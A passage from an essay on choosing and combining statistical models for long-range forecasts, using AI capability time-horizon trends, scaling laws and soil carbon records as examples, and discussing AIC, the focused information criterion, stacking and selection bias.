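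Changes of pace have been too rare for us to estimate how often to expect another. The time-horizon record covers nearly eight years and includes one generally recognised change, around 2024. If changes happen at random at a constant rate, one in eight years suggests a 22% chance of at least one more in the next two years. But a single event is consistent with rates that put this chance anywhere from under 1% to about 75%. Neither AIC nor cross-validation adds this uncertainty to the forecast, so a forecaster has to add it by judgement.

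The criteria's assumptions hold better for scaling laws, as long as a laboratory keeps its data and training method fixed. Changing either one starts a new process, and the old constants may no longer apply.

### Knowledge from outside the data

In a soil model, the carbon stock at the end of the year equals the stock at the start plus inputs minus losses, and earlier studies have measured how fast carbon decays. This balance and the earlier measurements strongly constrained the models at Tarlee and Brigalow, where the records barely changed the estimate of the main decay rate.

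For the eleven-point record, suppose other studies suggest that the curvature is probably near zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the curvature estimated from the data. Combining the two sources reduces the quadratic's typical error from 7.5σ to 5.4σ. If the standard deviation from the other studies is one-tenth as large, the error falls to 1.6σ, almost as low as for a straight line when the trend is known to be straight.

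If that precise knowledge is wrong, the forecast's reported error is too small. When the true curvature is one standard error, a forecaster who reports an error of 1.6σ has an actual error of 7.4σ.

No law comparable to the conservation of carbon limits the curvature of AI trends. A time horizon cannot be negative, and chips and electricity limit the computation available for training. But a forecaster needs another fitted curve to turn a limit on computation into a limit on the time horizon. Scaling laws are somewhat more constrained, because the loss should fall as models and data grow and cannot go below the entropy of the text.

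### Testing at the intended distance

We can learn little from the eleven-point record by testing each curve as far ahead as the real forecast will go, though this is an obvious remedy, because the test yields only one score. The nearest equivalent is to fit the first six points and predict the eleventh, which is as far past the sixth as the sixth is past the first.

If the true curvature equals one standard error of its estimate from the full record, a line fitted to the first six points misses the eleventh by an average of 1.8σ. Noise alone typically produces a miss of 2.1σ, so the analyst could easily overlook the curvature. The same curvature shifts the real forecast by 7.3σ. Halving both the length of the record and the forecast distance reduces the effect of curvature to about a quarter, so a curve can pass this test and still fail badly at the intended distance.

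Epoch AI's six-month tests offer little support for a forecast several years ahead. A laboratory can test a scaling law properly by training one model near the target scale.

### Scoring the forecast itself

Claeskens and Hjort (2003), in *The focused information criterion*, introduced a method that looks suited to this problem. The analyst first names the quantity of interest, or focus, such as the trend's value at date 3. The criterion then estimates each model's squared error for that quantity:

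FIC = max(b² − τ, 0) + v

Here b is the estimated bias of the model's forecast, τ is the variance of that estimate, and v is the variance of the forecast. Subtracting τ corrects for noise, which makes b² too large on average.

Different questions can then have different best models. In data on 691 people with diabetes, Claeskens and Hjort compared 32 models of the risk of eye disease. AIC selected one model for everyone, which added pulse rate and urine protein to the basic variables. The focused criterion selected that same model for two of four patient groups. For the third group it added only body-mass index, and for the fourth a measure of blood sugar.

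However, the focus makes no difference when choosing between a line and a quadratic. The curvature's contributions to the squared bias and the variance both contain the factor (3² − 0.4)², which cancels when the analyst compares them. The focused criterion therefore selects the line whenever the estimated curvature is below 1.41 standard errors, just as AIC does, however far ahead the forecast is. Claeskens and Hjort show that the two criteria agree in large samples whenever the larger model has one extra parameter.

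With two or more extra parameters, the focused criterion's choice can depend on the focus. It also depends on which model the analyst treats as the widest, because the criterion measures bias against that model and assumes it is adequate. Suppose the estimated curvature is 2.5 standard errors from zero and a cubic term would not improve the fit at all. If the quadratic is the widest candidate, the focused criterion selects it, as AIC does.

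If we add the cubic to the candidates, the focused criterion switches to the line, even though the cubic fits no better. The cubic's forecast has a standard error of 40σ, so the line's estimated bias of 18σ is well within the noise, and the formula sets it to zero. The line then has an estimated error of 1.5σ, although its forecast is 18σ away from the quadratic's. The estimated bias is too uncertain to be useful for a forecast this far ahead.

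The theory behind the criterion treats the extra parameters as shrinking toward zero as the sample grows, which critics have questioned. Hjort and Claeskens (2003), in *Rejoinder to the discussants*, reply that this is a mathematical device for comparing bias with variance, not a belief about real parameters. They add that the approximations it gives are exact for means in linear regression, so the objection does not affect the eleven-point example.

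### Combining the curves

A forecaster can also keep several curves and weight them. In the table of forecast errors, the equal average has a lower typical error than AIC's choice when the true curvature is zero, one or two standard errors. It does worse at four, because it still gives half the weight to the line despite clear evidence against it.

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights by cross-validation. It finds the weights w₁ to w_K, none negative and summing to 1, that maximise

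Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, model k)

The inner sum is the weighted mixture's density at observation i, with every model fitted without that observation. Stacking mixes whole distributions instead of single predictions, so a combined forecast still shows when the curves' predictions differ.

Bayesian model averaging, the older method, weights each model by its posterior probability. This works if one of the candidates is true, but if none is, the weight on the closest candidate approaches 1 as data accumulate. In an example by Yao and colleagues, the data had a mean of 3.4, and the eight candidates had means fixed at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Model averaging came to put nearly all the weight on the candidate with mean 3, while stacking kept a mixture that predicted better except with very few observations.

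Stacking is also less sensitive than Bayesian averaging to the list of candidates. When Yao and colleagues added copies of one model, Bayesian averaging gave that model more and more weight, but the stacked forecast barely changed. This matters for AI trends because the list often includes many versions of the same idea. Five of Epoch AI's eight curves can only stay straight or speed up. If a forecaster gave all eight the same prior weight, those five would together start with 62.5% of the total.

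A very wide prior on a parameter can distort Bayesian averaging too. If the prior is already much wider than the plausible range, making it ten times wider divides the model's posterior probability by about ten, although its forecasts hardly change.

Stacking still needs enough data to estimate its weights, which Yao and colleagues found unstable in very small samples. The standard version also chooses the weights using leave-one-out scores. Shifting weight between a line and a slightly bent curve hardly changes these scores, but it greatly changes a distant forecast. A short record provides too few leave-future-out scores to use instead. With data on a dozen AI models, equal weights or weights chosen by judgement may be no worse than estimated ones, and their origin is easier to see.

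### The best of many noisy scores

The more curves an analyst tries, the more luck tends to inflate the best score. If eight curves forecast equally well and their scores have independent errors, the highest score is on average 1.4 standard errors above the true value. Scores on the same AI models are usually correlated, which reduces this excess. With a correlation of 0.75 between every pair, the excess is half as large, about 0.7 standard errors. Analysts also choose start dates, benchmarks and which AI models to include, so the number of comparisons is often larger than the number of curves.

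A standard error calculated for the selected curve does not account for this search. Claeskens and Hjort warn that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when the analyst has used the same data to choose the model. Methods that correct for the choice exist, but they require either a selection procedure that the analyst can specify or a fixed list of candidates, and an informal search through graphs and formulas provides neither.

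Cross-validation can even mislead systematically. Sivula and colleagues found that when an extra term has no real effect, its estimated advantage and its true advantage are negatively correlated. This happens because noise sometimes resembles an effect. The larger model then scores well on the held-out points, which contain the same accidental pattern, but it has fitted a false effect and will predict new data worse. The correlation became more noticeable in larger samples.

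When there are many candidate models, Sivula and colleagues recommend starting from one rich reference model that predicts well, then looking for a smaller model that gives nearly the same predictions. Soil scientists could try this with a detailed carbon model whose decay rates come from other experiments. AI forecasters have no comparably trusted model of capability growth.
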